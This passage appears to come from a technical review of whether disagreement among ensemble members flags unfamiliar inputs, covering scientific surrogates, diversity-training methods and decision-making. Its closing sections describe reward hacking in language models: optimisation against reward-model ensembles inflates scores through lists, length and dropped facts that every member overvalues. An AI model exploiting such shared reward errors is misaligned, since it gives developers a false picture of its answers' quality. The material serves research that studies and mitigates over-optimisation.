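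Disagreement among the ensemble members grew when the forecasts got worse, but the size of the increase did not show how much worse they were. Disagreement grew most at the shortest ranges, while the relative increase in NLL was larger for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, but disagreement grew by similar amounts for all starting conditions.

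### Brain scans with artificial faults

Medical researchers want a warning when a scanner produces images unlike those in the training data. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks with different seeds to outline brain tumours in magnetic resonance scans. They then degraded 271 scans not used in training by adding noise or blur, making the brightness uneven, or changing the contrast.

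Severe uneven brightness lowered a single network's average Dice score from 0.900 to 0.882. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 1 being a perfect match. The network's calibration error rose by about 25%, but its estimated uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by about 23% under severe uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur.

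These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is in squared units, and the single network's uncertainty as a probability. Taking square roots reduces the increases of 23% and 31% to about 11% and 14%, which are still more than 5%.

The study does not report how well disagreement separated degraded scans from clean ones. The researchers also measured disagreement only in and around the true and predicted tumour regions. A hospital would not know the true tumour region in a new scan, so it could not compute disagreement the same way.

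Real scans from unfamiliar patients are a harder test. A different ensemble of five networks had a Dice score of 0.875 for whole tumours on the official validation scans of the competition that supplied the data, compared with 0.925 for single networks on held-out training cases. A typical error was missing small, separate tumours. The researchers could not test whether disagreement among the networks would have flagged such cases.

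### Cars with an unfamiliar shape

Engineers use neural surrogates, networks that imitate slow physical simulations, to compare designs quickly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of five networks trained to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. The test included notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estate cars, which have a squarer rear and differ more from fastbacks than notchbacks do.

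The table compares both groups with unseen fastbacks. The first two columns show the average on the new shape divided by the average on fastbacks.

| New shape | Disagreement about pressure | Pressure error | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 1.007 | 1.037 | 0.562 |
| Estate | 1.108 | 1.346 | 0.883 |

Disagreement detected most estate cars and was better at this than the two other methods tested, a Gaussian process on top of a network (0.719) and dropout (0.650). None of the methods reliably detected notchbacks, but missing them matters less because the error on them was only 4% higher.

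An 11% increase in disagreement was enough for good detection because the score varied little between familiar cars. Readers can therefore infer little about detection from average percentage changes, such as those in the tumour study, unless they also know how much the score varies between ordinary cases.

Disagreement again grew more slowly than error. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained only 68% on fastbacks, so Tangsali and colleagues widened them by factors fitted on other fastbacks. The widened intervals contained about 95% of the true values on all three shapes. This last figure covers three components of friction as well as pressure, and the error grew much less for friction, so the figure may not conflict with the growth in pressure error.

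The intervals were less useful for drag, the number a designer would care about most. The average drag error rose from 5.7% on fastbacks to 9.9% on estate cars, and disagreement about drag did not consistently identify the cars with the largest errors. The researchers attribute this partly to a bias shared by the predictions, which cannot be detected by comparing them with each other.

### Solving differential equations

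The most favourable results come from networks that learn to solve differential equations. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on three equations that describe how heat or fluid spreads through a material. Each network took one physical constant as input and predicted the solution at many points. For the heat equation, the constant was between 1 and 5 in training and between 7 and 8 in the hardest test.

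The main score measures how closely the uncertainty matches the pattern of errors, where a score near 0 means a close match and 1 or more means no useful relation. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored about 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. The ensemble's score stayed low on small, medium and large shifts in all three equations, while the other methods' scores, including those of dropout and a Bayesian approximation, generally got worse as the shift grew.

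The score rescales the uncertainty before comparing it with the errors, so an ensemble can score well even if its error bars are far too short. In the heat example, though, the true solution lay within three standard deviations of the ensemble's average. Because the score compares uncertainty with error within each test set, it does not directly show whether disagreement would keep growing as the constant moved further from the training range, a question the carbon study answered.

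Mouli and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the source of the disagreement. The members' second-to-last layers produced different features for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The last layer turned these features into nearly the same solution on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs the differences remained in the final output. This shows where the disagreement arises, but doesn't explain why it persists here and fades in the carbon models.

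### Possible reasons for the different results

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't establish one.

| Case | Shift | Output and loss | Members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon crystals | Up to 20% compression or stretching | Energy and forces; squared error | 100, made in four ways | Rose slowly, then levelled off or fell |
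| Six other elements | Stronger compression and stretching | Energy and forces; regression loss | 3 seeds | Peaked at 49 times its normal level or more |
| El Niño | Changed variability in a simulated future | Four classes; cross-entropy | 100 seeds | Rose with average error |
| Brain tumours | Artificial image faults with a small loss of accuracy | Class of each point in the scan; cross-entropy and Dice loss | 3 seeds | Rose |
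| Cars | New body shape, pressure error up by 35% at most | Pressure and friction; no predicted variance | 5 seeds | Rose more slowly than pressure error |
| Differential equations | Physical constant outside the training range | Solution at many points; relative squared error | 10 seeds | Matched the pattern of errors |

The severity of the shift is a plausible explanation. Disagreement about carbon also rose at first, and the tumour and car tests may have stopped before disagreement would have fallen. Shet and colleagues deliberately limited how much they degraded the scans. No one has tested this explanation by making the shift in those tasks progressively stronger. The large increases in disagreement about the six other elements suggest that severity alone is not a sufficient explanation, unless that disagreement later fell from its peak.

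The choice of loss does not explain why some ensembles succeeded and one failed, since networks trained with squared error were used in both cases. It does affect whether users have any warning besides disagreement between members. The carbon, car and differential-equation ensembles predicted no variance, so disagreement was the only warning. The El Niño members also predicted their own uncertainty, but it decreased when it should have increased.

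The carbon pattern appeared both in an ensemble of 100 separately initialised networks and in one made from snapshots of a single network, so it is hard to explain by too few members or by similarity that comes from how the members were made. The members may still have become similar on extreme inputs for a reason that all four methods share, such as the same architecture and almost the same data.

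The number of ways in which the input can vary might also affect how much members disagree. The differential-equation networks extrapolated along a single physical constant, and in regression with few inputs, members' predictions often diverge outside the training data. But the compressed crystals also followed a single path as their spacing changed, and disagreement fell. This explanation is a conjecture, as is the explanation that the carbon models' predictions revert.

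## Attempts to make ensemble members differ on unfamiliar inputs

If disagreement fails to identify unfamiliar inputs because the members compute nearly the same function away from the training data, making their functions differ there should fix the problem. Several methods try to do this, so they also test the explanation. For disagreement to be a useful signal, it must rise more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Members that differ on familiar inputs may also lose accuracy.

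### A different default for each member

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) studies agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring a reward. If an agent has never received a reward, all members of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in situations the agent has never encountered. Zero is the OCS for such data, and when every member predicts it, the agent has no reason to explore.

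One way to make ensemble members differ on unfamiliar inputs is to make each member the sum of two networks, f_k(x) + p_k(x). The prior function p_k is a network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits the labels. f_k learns to compensate for p_k on the training data, but nothing makes it do so on other inputs.

Suppose the training labels average 10 and each of two priors averages 0 over the training inputs. The trained parts of both members then have the same optimal constant solution (OCS), 10. If both trained parts revert fully to the OCS on an unfamiliar input where the priors output 3 and −2, the members predict 13 and 8, and the variance of their means is 6.25. In an ordinary ensemble, two members that revert fully both predict 10, so the variance is zero.

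More generally, if a prior averages c over the training inputs, the member's trained part reverts to 10 − c. The member then predicts 10 plus the prior's output at the new input minus c. Disagreement therefore returns only if the priors' outputs on the unfamiliar input differ from their averages over the training inputs. The amount of disagreement also depends on the scale the user chooses for the priors. Doubling the priors' outputs in the example gives predictions of 16 and 6, with a variance of 25, even though the training data are the same.

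In linear models, the method is exactly Bayesian. Let θ̃ be random weights drawn from a prior with variance λ, and let ỹᵢ be the label yᵢ plus random noise of variance σ². Osband and colleagues show that

θ̃ + arg min over θ of [Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀ(θ̃ + θ))² + (σ²/λ)‖θ‖²]

is a draw from the exact posterior. Each member is one such draw. He and colleagues later obtained a similar result for infinitely wide networks.

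Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on a task in which the agent had to choose the right action at each of N steps, with a small penalty along the way, to earn a reward at the end. Any other sequence of actions earned a total of zero or less. Only the ensemble with priors still learned efficiently when N was large, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Pulling each member's weights towards its random starting values barely helped, although this is equivalent to adding priors in the linear case. On a second task, swinging up and balancing a pole, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive reward.

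These results are good evidence that priors restore useful disagreement about unvisited situations, but the researchers did not measure OOD detection. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also found that priors were crucial for improving on plain ensembles, in this case at predicting several labels jointly. Its priors came from the same process that generated the data, which is impossible to arrange for photographs.

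### Large weights on rarely used features

Training usually keeps weights small. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, do the opposite. Each member minimises

L(θ) − λ · (1/d) Σₖ log θₖ²

where L is the training loss and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights. The switch λ is 1 while the loss is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so training enlarges the weights only as long as the network still fits the data. In the regression tests, the threshold was 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble.

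For a linear model, they assume that the members' weights scatter around the correct weights θ* as widely as the permitted loss allows. The variance of weight k across members is then

σₖ² = max(c/sₖ² − θₖ*², 0)

where sₖ² is the average squared value of feature k in the training data and c grows with the permitted loss. Suppose that c is 0.01, both correct weights are 0, and two features have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The weight variances are 0.01 and 1. On an input with both features at their typical size, the variance of the prediction is 0.01 × 1² + 1 × 0.1² = 0.02. If the second feature is ten times its usual size, the variance is 1.01.

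This counteracts the mechanism that Kang and colleagues proposed for reversion, because it puts large weights in directions where trained weights would otherwise be close to zero. But if a feature is so useful that θₖ*² exceeds c/sₖ², the formula gives its weight no variance, and the members agree however extreme that feature becomes.

de Mathelin and colleagues trained ensembles of five to count vehicles in traffic-camera images. On images from new cameras, the NLL fell from 6.04 for an ordinary ensemble to 3.64, while on familiar cameras it rose from 1.03 to 1.18. On images in which a bus blocked much of the view, it fell from 3.66 to 2.99. On images blurred by raindrops, it did not improve. The networks also predicted variances, so the gains may come partly from member uncertainty.

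The method failed at first in classification because, with a softmax, large weights make a network more confident on unfamiliar inputs, as the theory of saturating classifiers implies. The researchers therefore removed the softmax and trained with squared error. They also trained an ordinary ensemble this way, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the new training setup. The table gives AUROCs.

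| Training data and OOD data | Ordinary ensemble, cross-entropy | Ordinary ensemble, squared error | Anti-regularised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST); digits | 0.627 | 0.930 | 0.974 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST); CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

The ensemble with large weights did better than the squared-error ensemble in all four tests, by 0.012 to 0.067. But most of the large gain on digits came from changing the loss and the score that goes with it. On CIFAR-100, the anti-regularised ensemble did worse than an ordinary one. The score measures how far the outputs are from a perfectly confident answer, so these tests do not isolate disagreement between members.

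### Training members to contradict each other

A more direct approach shows the members unfamiliar inputs during training and penalises agreement on them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. They train the first member normally. The second minimises its ordinary loss on the labelled data plus α times the sum, over unlabelled OOD inputs, of

A = −log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

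where p₁ and p₂ are the first member's probabilities for the two classes and q₁ and q₂ are the second member's. The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. If both members give class A a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.92. If the second member gives it 0.01 instead, the penalty is 0.02.

With two balanced classes, D-BAT can make members disagree when they are confident in the same prediction, but not when the first member has fully reverted to 50:50. In that case, the formula gives a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the second member predicts, so the penalty does not push the second member away from 50:50.

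D-BAT is mainly meant to make ensemble members use different features. In one test, both colour and shape identified each digit in the training images, but the colours were random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on colour and classified 12.3% of the test images correctly. The better of two D-BAT members classified 90.2% correctly when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution. In a variant that used only the digits 0 to 4 for training and testing and drew the unlabelled images from the digits 5 to 9, the ordinary network scored 27.1% and the better D-BAT member scored 90.1%.

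The gains on real images varied. On cancer images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from another hospital. On OfficeHome, it rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

To test uncertainty, Pagliardini and colleagues also trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100. They trained the D-BAT members to disagree on images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes. Ordinary ensembles gave many CIFAR-100 images a top probability above 0.9, while most top probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7. D-BAT lowered accuracy on the familiar classes from 92% to 91.2%. Members trained to disagree on one set of classes can thus also disagree on new ones, though both sets of unfamiliar images were small photographs of everyday things.

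The method's weakness is that someone must choose the unlabelled images. If these are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second member can use the same features as the first and reverse the first member's answer whenever it detects an image of the unlabelled kind. For example, if all the unlabelled images are blurred, the members could learn to disagree on blurred images but still agree on a sharp image of an unknown object.

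### Disagreement without unfamiliar data

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, replace the unlabelled images with difficult training examples. They add a version of the D-BAT penalty to the usual loss and weight it for each example n by

αₙ = ℓₙ / (average ℓ in the batch)²

where ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on that example. An example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 when the average is 2, early in training, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. To save computation, they apply the penalty to one random pair of members at a time and train only the last two layers of a large pre-trained image network.

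They detect OOD images with a diversity score, Σ_c maxₘ pₘ_c, which sums the highest probability any member gives each class. (They also divide by the number of classes, which doesn't change how images rank.) The score measures only disagreement, because it is 1 whenever all members give the same probabilities, however confident they are. With two classes, it rises to 1.98 when two members each give 0.99 to a different class. The table gives AUROCs for ensembles of five networks trained on ImageNet.

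| Ensemble and score | Mild corruption | Strong corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highest averaged probability | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary, diversity score | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Penalty on unlabelled artistic images, diversity score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Penalty on hard training images, diversity score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

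Disagreement among the members of an ordinary ensemble was a poor detector of images from iNaturalist and OpenImages, whose objects lie outside ImageNet's classes, but it became an excellent one after the members were trained for diversity. This is the clearest evidence that disagreement can fail because the members are too similar. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 85.5% to 82.9% when the diversity training used hard training images, but only to 85.2% when it used unlabelled artistic images.

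The improvement looks larger than it would against a full deep ensemble, because the five ordinary members shared all but their last two layers and gave an average of 1.05 different labels per clean image. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose which ensembles to report by their detection performance on the same OOD datasets. The ordinary ensemble's averaged prediction, which does not depend on disagreement between members, already had an AUROC of 0.958 on iNaturalist.

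A larger problem with the figures for corrupted images is that the ensemble with the best results classified only 1.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its five members gave five different labels to nearly every image, clean or corrupted. The diversity score was still somewhat higher on corrupted images (4.16 for mild corruption and 4.46 for strong) than on clean ones (3.98), so ranking images by this score could help separate the two. Such an ensemble might be used alongside another model to flag corrupted images, but it could not make the predictions itself.

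### Why forced diversity can do harm

That ensemble is an extreme case of a more general conflict. Let D be the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction, which is zero when all members make the same prediction and grows as they diverge. Two groups of researchers have trained ensembles with the loss

average member loss − β · D

With β = 0, the members train independently, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the loss of the averaged prediction, so the ensemble trains as one model.

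Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this and three similar ways of encouraging diversity in a study of 574 ensembles. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. The ImageNet accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 70.2% at β = 0.9. Discouraging diversity left 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks as good or better.

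Training for diversity can hurt ensembles of large classifiers, and the researchers explain why in geometric terms. Large classifiers are right and confident about most familiar images, so their predictions crowd into one corner of the space of possible probabilities. Members can then move apart only if some of them leave the corner, which means giving the correct class a lower probability. If two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and training for diversity pushes one of them down to 0.70, the average falls to 0.845 and the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.014 to 0.24 bits. Regression has no such corners, so members' errors can cancel out. If the right answer is 12, for example, predictions of 10 and 14 still average 12. The researchers found that large regression ensembles can benefit from training for diversity.

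Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the added diversity was greatest. The extra diversity would matter little if it appeared only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong.

The argument concerns disagreement on familiar inputs, and the study measured accuracy, including on CIFAR-10.1, and calibration, but not the detection of unfamiliar classes. Neither is therefore evidence against randomised priors or D-BAT, which aim to add disagreement on other inputs. D-BAT's small loss of accuracy is consistent with this. The argument does apply to methods that penalise agreement on labelled training examples, because two members that give an image different labels cannot both be right. Repulsive ensembles penalise similar outputs on training batches, so they also risk losing accuracy.

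Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that measured diversity can also rise without improving the ensemble's prediction. Suppose two members both correctly predict 12. If one shifts to 2 and the other to 22, the average is still 12, but the variance of the means rises from 0 to 100. At β = 1, squared-error training doesn't prevent this, because the members' average error also rises by 100 and the two changes cancel. At β = 1.1, the shift lowers the loss by 10, and larger shifts lower it without limit.

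In tests on tabular data, disagreement grew sharply as β approached 1, often exceeding the ensemble's squared error. Jeffares and colleagues then subtracted each member's offset, the average difference between its predictions and the ensemble's. This left the averaged prediction unchanged and typically removed about half of the disagreement at β = 1. Randomly dropping some members raised the error steeply because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled.

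On ImageNet, all eight network designs did worse with joint training. For example, five ResNet-18 networks classified 62.7% of images correctly instead of 68.1%.

A constant offset between members' predictions adds the same disagreement to every input, so it does not help identify unfamiliar ones. Members can therefore disagree strongly without having learned different things.

### Cheap members from one trained network

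Two methods from 2026 create ensemble members without training several full networks. As with Kirsch's attempt to extract an ensemble from one wide network, the disagreement between members may come from the procedure that creates them.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, freeze one network and train many small output layers, called heads, on its features. Ordinary heads end up computing nearly the same function. Forcing their weight vectors to be at right angles helps only partly, since different weights can still produce similar predictions. The researchers therefore penalise correlations between the heads' internal activations Z on N training inputs:

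(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

where K is the number of heads, D the number of activations in each and I the identity matrix.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of disagreement above that of heads with orthogonal weights, from 0.843 to 0.858 on similar images and from 0.892 to 0.912 on more distant ones. Increasing the penalty to eight times its best strength lowered the two figures to 0.765 and 0.833. The single frozen network's highest class probability did about as well as the best heads, at 0.859 and 0.909, and the distance to the nearest training features did better, at 0.887 and 0.934.

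The most instructive result came from a weaker network, which was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and had an accuracy of 81%. Variance here means the variance of the members' probabilities on familiar images.

| Method | Variance (× 10⁻³) | AUROC, other CIFAR-10 classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest class probability | – | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Ten heads, weights at right angles | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
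| Ten heads, uncorrelated activations | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Ten separate networks | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The penalty increased the heads' variance about 170-fold, but detection got worse. Gillis and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the features. If the frozen network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, every head receives the same input for both, so the heads cannot separate the two images however much they differ from one another. The added variance did improve calibration on familiar images, but it did not indicate missing knowledge about new classes.

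*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) starts from a trained network and adds random noise to the weights of a hidden layer. It then adjusts the next layer by least squares so that the layer's outputs on familiar inputs (the calibration data) stay close to the original ones. Repeating this with different noise produces the ensemble members.

For example, suppose a unit outputs 2 on familiar inputs and the next layer multiplies this by 3, giving 6. Noise raises the unit's output to 2.5, and the correction lowers the multiplier to 2.4, which gives 6 again. On an unfamiliar input, the same unit might output 2 without the noise but 4 with it. The lowered multiplier then gives 9.6 instead of 6, and members with different noise will give different values.

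In general, the error left at an input x after the correction is

Θ[Δ(x) − Σᵢ αᵢ Δ(xᵢ)]

where Θ contains the next layer's original weights, Δ is the change that the noise causes in the hidden features, xᵢ are the calibration inputs, and αᵢ are coefficients from the least-squares fit. The members disagree at x to the extent that the effect of the noise there cannot be predicted from its effect on the calibration data. An unfamiliar input on which the effect is predictable produces little disagreement, as Quint points out. In a test on a simulated walking robot, disagreement did rise with distance from the calibration data.

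The noise therefore sets the overall size of the disagreement, while the calibration data influence where it appears. This disagreement is more informative than noise alone, but it is not the same as uncertainty about the right answer, because the correction copies the original network's outputs and uses no labels. If someone added unlabelled images from a new hospital to the calibration data, the members would be fitted to agree on such images, even if the original network's diagnoses there were wrong. In an ordinary deep ensemble, or one with randomised priors, new training examples bring the members together by teaching them the correct labels.

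## What happens when decisions rely on ensemble uncertainty

The harm a network causes on unfamiliar inputs depends on the action its prediction triggers. When a prediction reverts to the optimal constant solution (OCS), it can lead one system to request help and another to make a serious mistake.

### Learning when to abstain

Kang and colleagues tested this with agents that could decline to classify an image. As in their reversion experiments, the agents received a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability that it is right is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

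One agent predicts the reward of every option and picks the option with the highest prediction. With ten balanced classes, when its predictions fully revert to the OCS, it predicts −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. The other agent is a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy, which picks the most probable answer. Abstaining was never the right answer in its training data, so its OCS assigns zero probability to abstaining.

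Even partial reversion can make the predicted reward negative. Suppose the reward predictor would predict a reward of 1 for some class without reversion, and reversion moves this prediction a fraction r of the way to −3.5. The prediction is then 1 − 4.5r, which falls below 0 once r exceeds about 0.22.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. They also built an oracle, a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below the ideal threshold. They calibrated it on the shifted test data, which neither the reward predictor nor the standard classifier saw, so its reward is roughly the best achievable. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward predictor increasingly outperformed the standard classifier, and the gap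 between the reward predictor and the oracle was small by comparison.

The experiment does not show that predicting rewards is better than predicting classes. A classifier that abstained below 80% confidence would also benefit from reversion, because its ten class probabilities would all be near 10%, far below the threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably no better than the best existing methods for abstaining. They also don't know when or how far users can rely on reversion, and they did not test tasks that need a series of decisions.

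Each agent used a single network, but if all members of an ensemble of reward predictors revert, their average still leads to abstention. A system that abstains only when members disagree would not abstain on those inputs, because the disagreement is zero.

### When the default is a risky action

The OCS depends on the training labels and the loss, so it may not correspond to a cautious action. Suppose the rewards stay the same but a share q of the training labels belongs to one class. The average reward for predicting that class is q − 4(1 − q), or 5q − 4, which is positive when q is above 0.8. In the MolHIV data, where about 96.5% of molecules are negative, the average reward for predicting negative is 0.825. An agent that fully reverted to the OCS would label every unfamiliar molecule negative, and an ensemble of such agents would do so unanimously.

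Regression can have the same problem. Suppose a network learns to copy the speeds of human drivers, which average 90 km/h. If its predictions revert fully to that average on an icy road unlike any in its training data, it will choose 90 km/h.

Changing the penalties can change the default action. If the penalty for wrongly calling a molecule negative were 100 points instead of 4, the average reward for naming that class would be 0.965 − 3.5, or about −2.5, and the reverted agent would abstain. A designer can calculate this before training.

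Unequal costs also make a single disagreement score less useful, because it doesn't show which class the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide mutual information into approximate contributions from each class,

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

where μ_k is the average probability that the members give class k and σ_k² is the variance of those probabilities. Suppose that two members give a dangerous disease probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09, while they give a harmless condition 0.46 and 0.54. The variance is the same for both, but the disease contributes ten times as much, because its average probability is 0.05 instead of 0.50.

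They tested the measure on photographs of the retina, where two of four grades of diabetic eye disease require treatment. Choosing which cases to defer by the contributions of those two grades lowered the risk on the remaining cases by 34.7% compared with choosing by mutual information. The predictions were samples from one Bayesian network, and the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the result is evidence about handling errors of unequal severity more than about distribution shift.

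### Reward models and the search for high scores

An ensemble faces a harder test when a system searches for inputs that its members score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. The usual training method assumes that the person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

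where r is the score. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, for example, the probability is 88%. Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

Either method changes the distribution of the answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on the answers it learned from but unreliable on those the optimised language model writes. Optimisation also favours answers whose scores are too high. If it continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

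In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seed. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people.

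They compared the members' average score with two more cautious scores: the lowest score from any member, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table gives an example in which the true quality of an answer is 2.

| Scores from five members | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The cautious scores correct an error that one member makes, but they have no effect on an error that all members share.

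Coste and colleagues first used the scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. The two cautious scores did not lead to over-optimisation, but the average did when some preferences were reversed. All three scores gave higher final quality than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% when some were reversed. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to do the same, and that penalty noticeably lowered quality.

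Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with real human preferences. They pre-trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times to make 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar answers, but they disagreed more as optimisation changed the answers, especially when the models came from different pre-training runs.

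Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pre-training runs. On a task of summarising online posts, when a single reward model chose the summary, an evaluator preferred it to one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pre-training and 90.0% for one whose members did not. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average made little difference.

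Even the more varied ensembles encouraged some faults. Optimising for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when optimised for quality, but became shorter and lost their numbers when optimised for factual accuracy. Average disagreement between reward models rose during optimisation, but it gave no protection against these changes because every member of the ensemble overvalued them.

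Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. If the scores reverted to the OCS instead, they would move towards zero. The usual loss depends only on differences between scores, so any constant score is optimal, but the researchers add a small penalty that makes zero the best constant. Training would not push a language model towards an answer that scores zero if its answers already scored higher. Over-optimisation must therefore involve answers whose scores do not revert, much as the deliberately altered digits moved a classifier's predictions away from the OCS.

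### Why shared errors go unnoticed

Later work explains how errors can grow while disagreement falls. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. If the models have no constant differences in how they score a given question, then

variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

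expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two always add up to σ², so a larger shared error means less disagreement. The table shows this for four reward models with σ² = 1. Its last column gives J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
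|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

In one of their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If four reward models all score an answer 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 4 with every score 3 points too high.

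Searching through more answers makes the problem worse. If errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the best score among K answers overstates that answer's true value by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average score. For 32 answers and four models, each with error variance σ² = 1, this limit is 1.3 when the models' errors are independent and 2.5 when their correlation is 0.9.

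In a test on school-level mathematics problems, the average score of five reward models overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single models' scores did, and it picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. Subtracting the models' disagreement from the average was not reliably better than the plain average, and neither was using the lowest of the five scores. But the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not detect small differences between these methods.

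Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement tracks the quality of individual answers, again as scored by a gold reward model. Disagreement between two reward models with different seeds had a correlation of −0.05 with quality on ordinary answers, and −0.70 on answers from a language model they had trained to make the two disagree. That training also favoured answers that one of the two reward models scored low, which probably explains part of the stronger correlation. Penalising disagreement would therefore add mostly noise on ordinary answers, though very high disagreement can still identify bad answers.

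The researchers trained new reward models using such answers as examples of bad ones. In tests on real preference data, the language model then kept improving for two to three times as many optimisation steps. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

Reward models can differ a great deal and still share important errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they disagreed substantially even about the difference in score between two answers. Constant offsets between the models cancel in such differences, so they cannot explain all of the disagreement.

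*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the network's size and starting point matter most. It recommends starting from a network already tuned to score answers. But if every member starts from the same network, the ensemble loses the variety that helped in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

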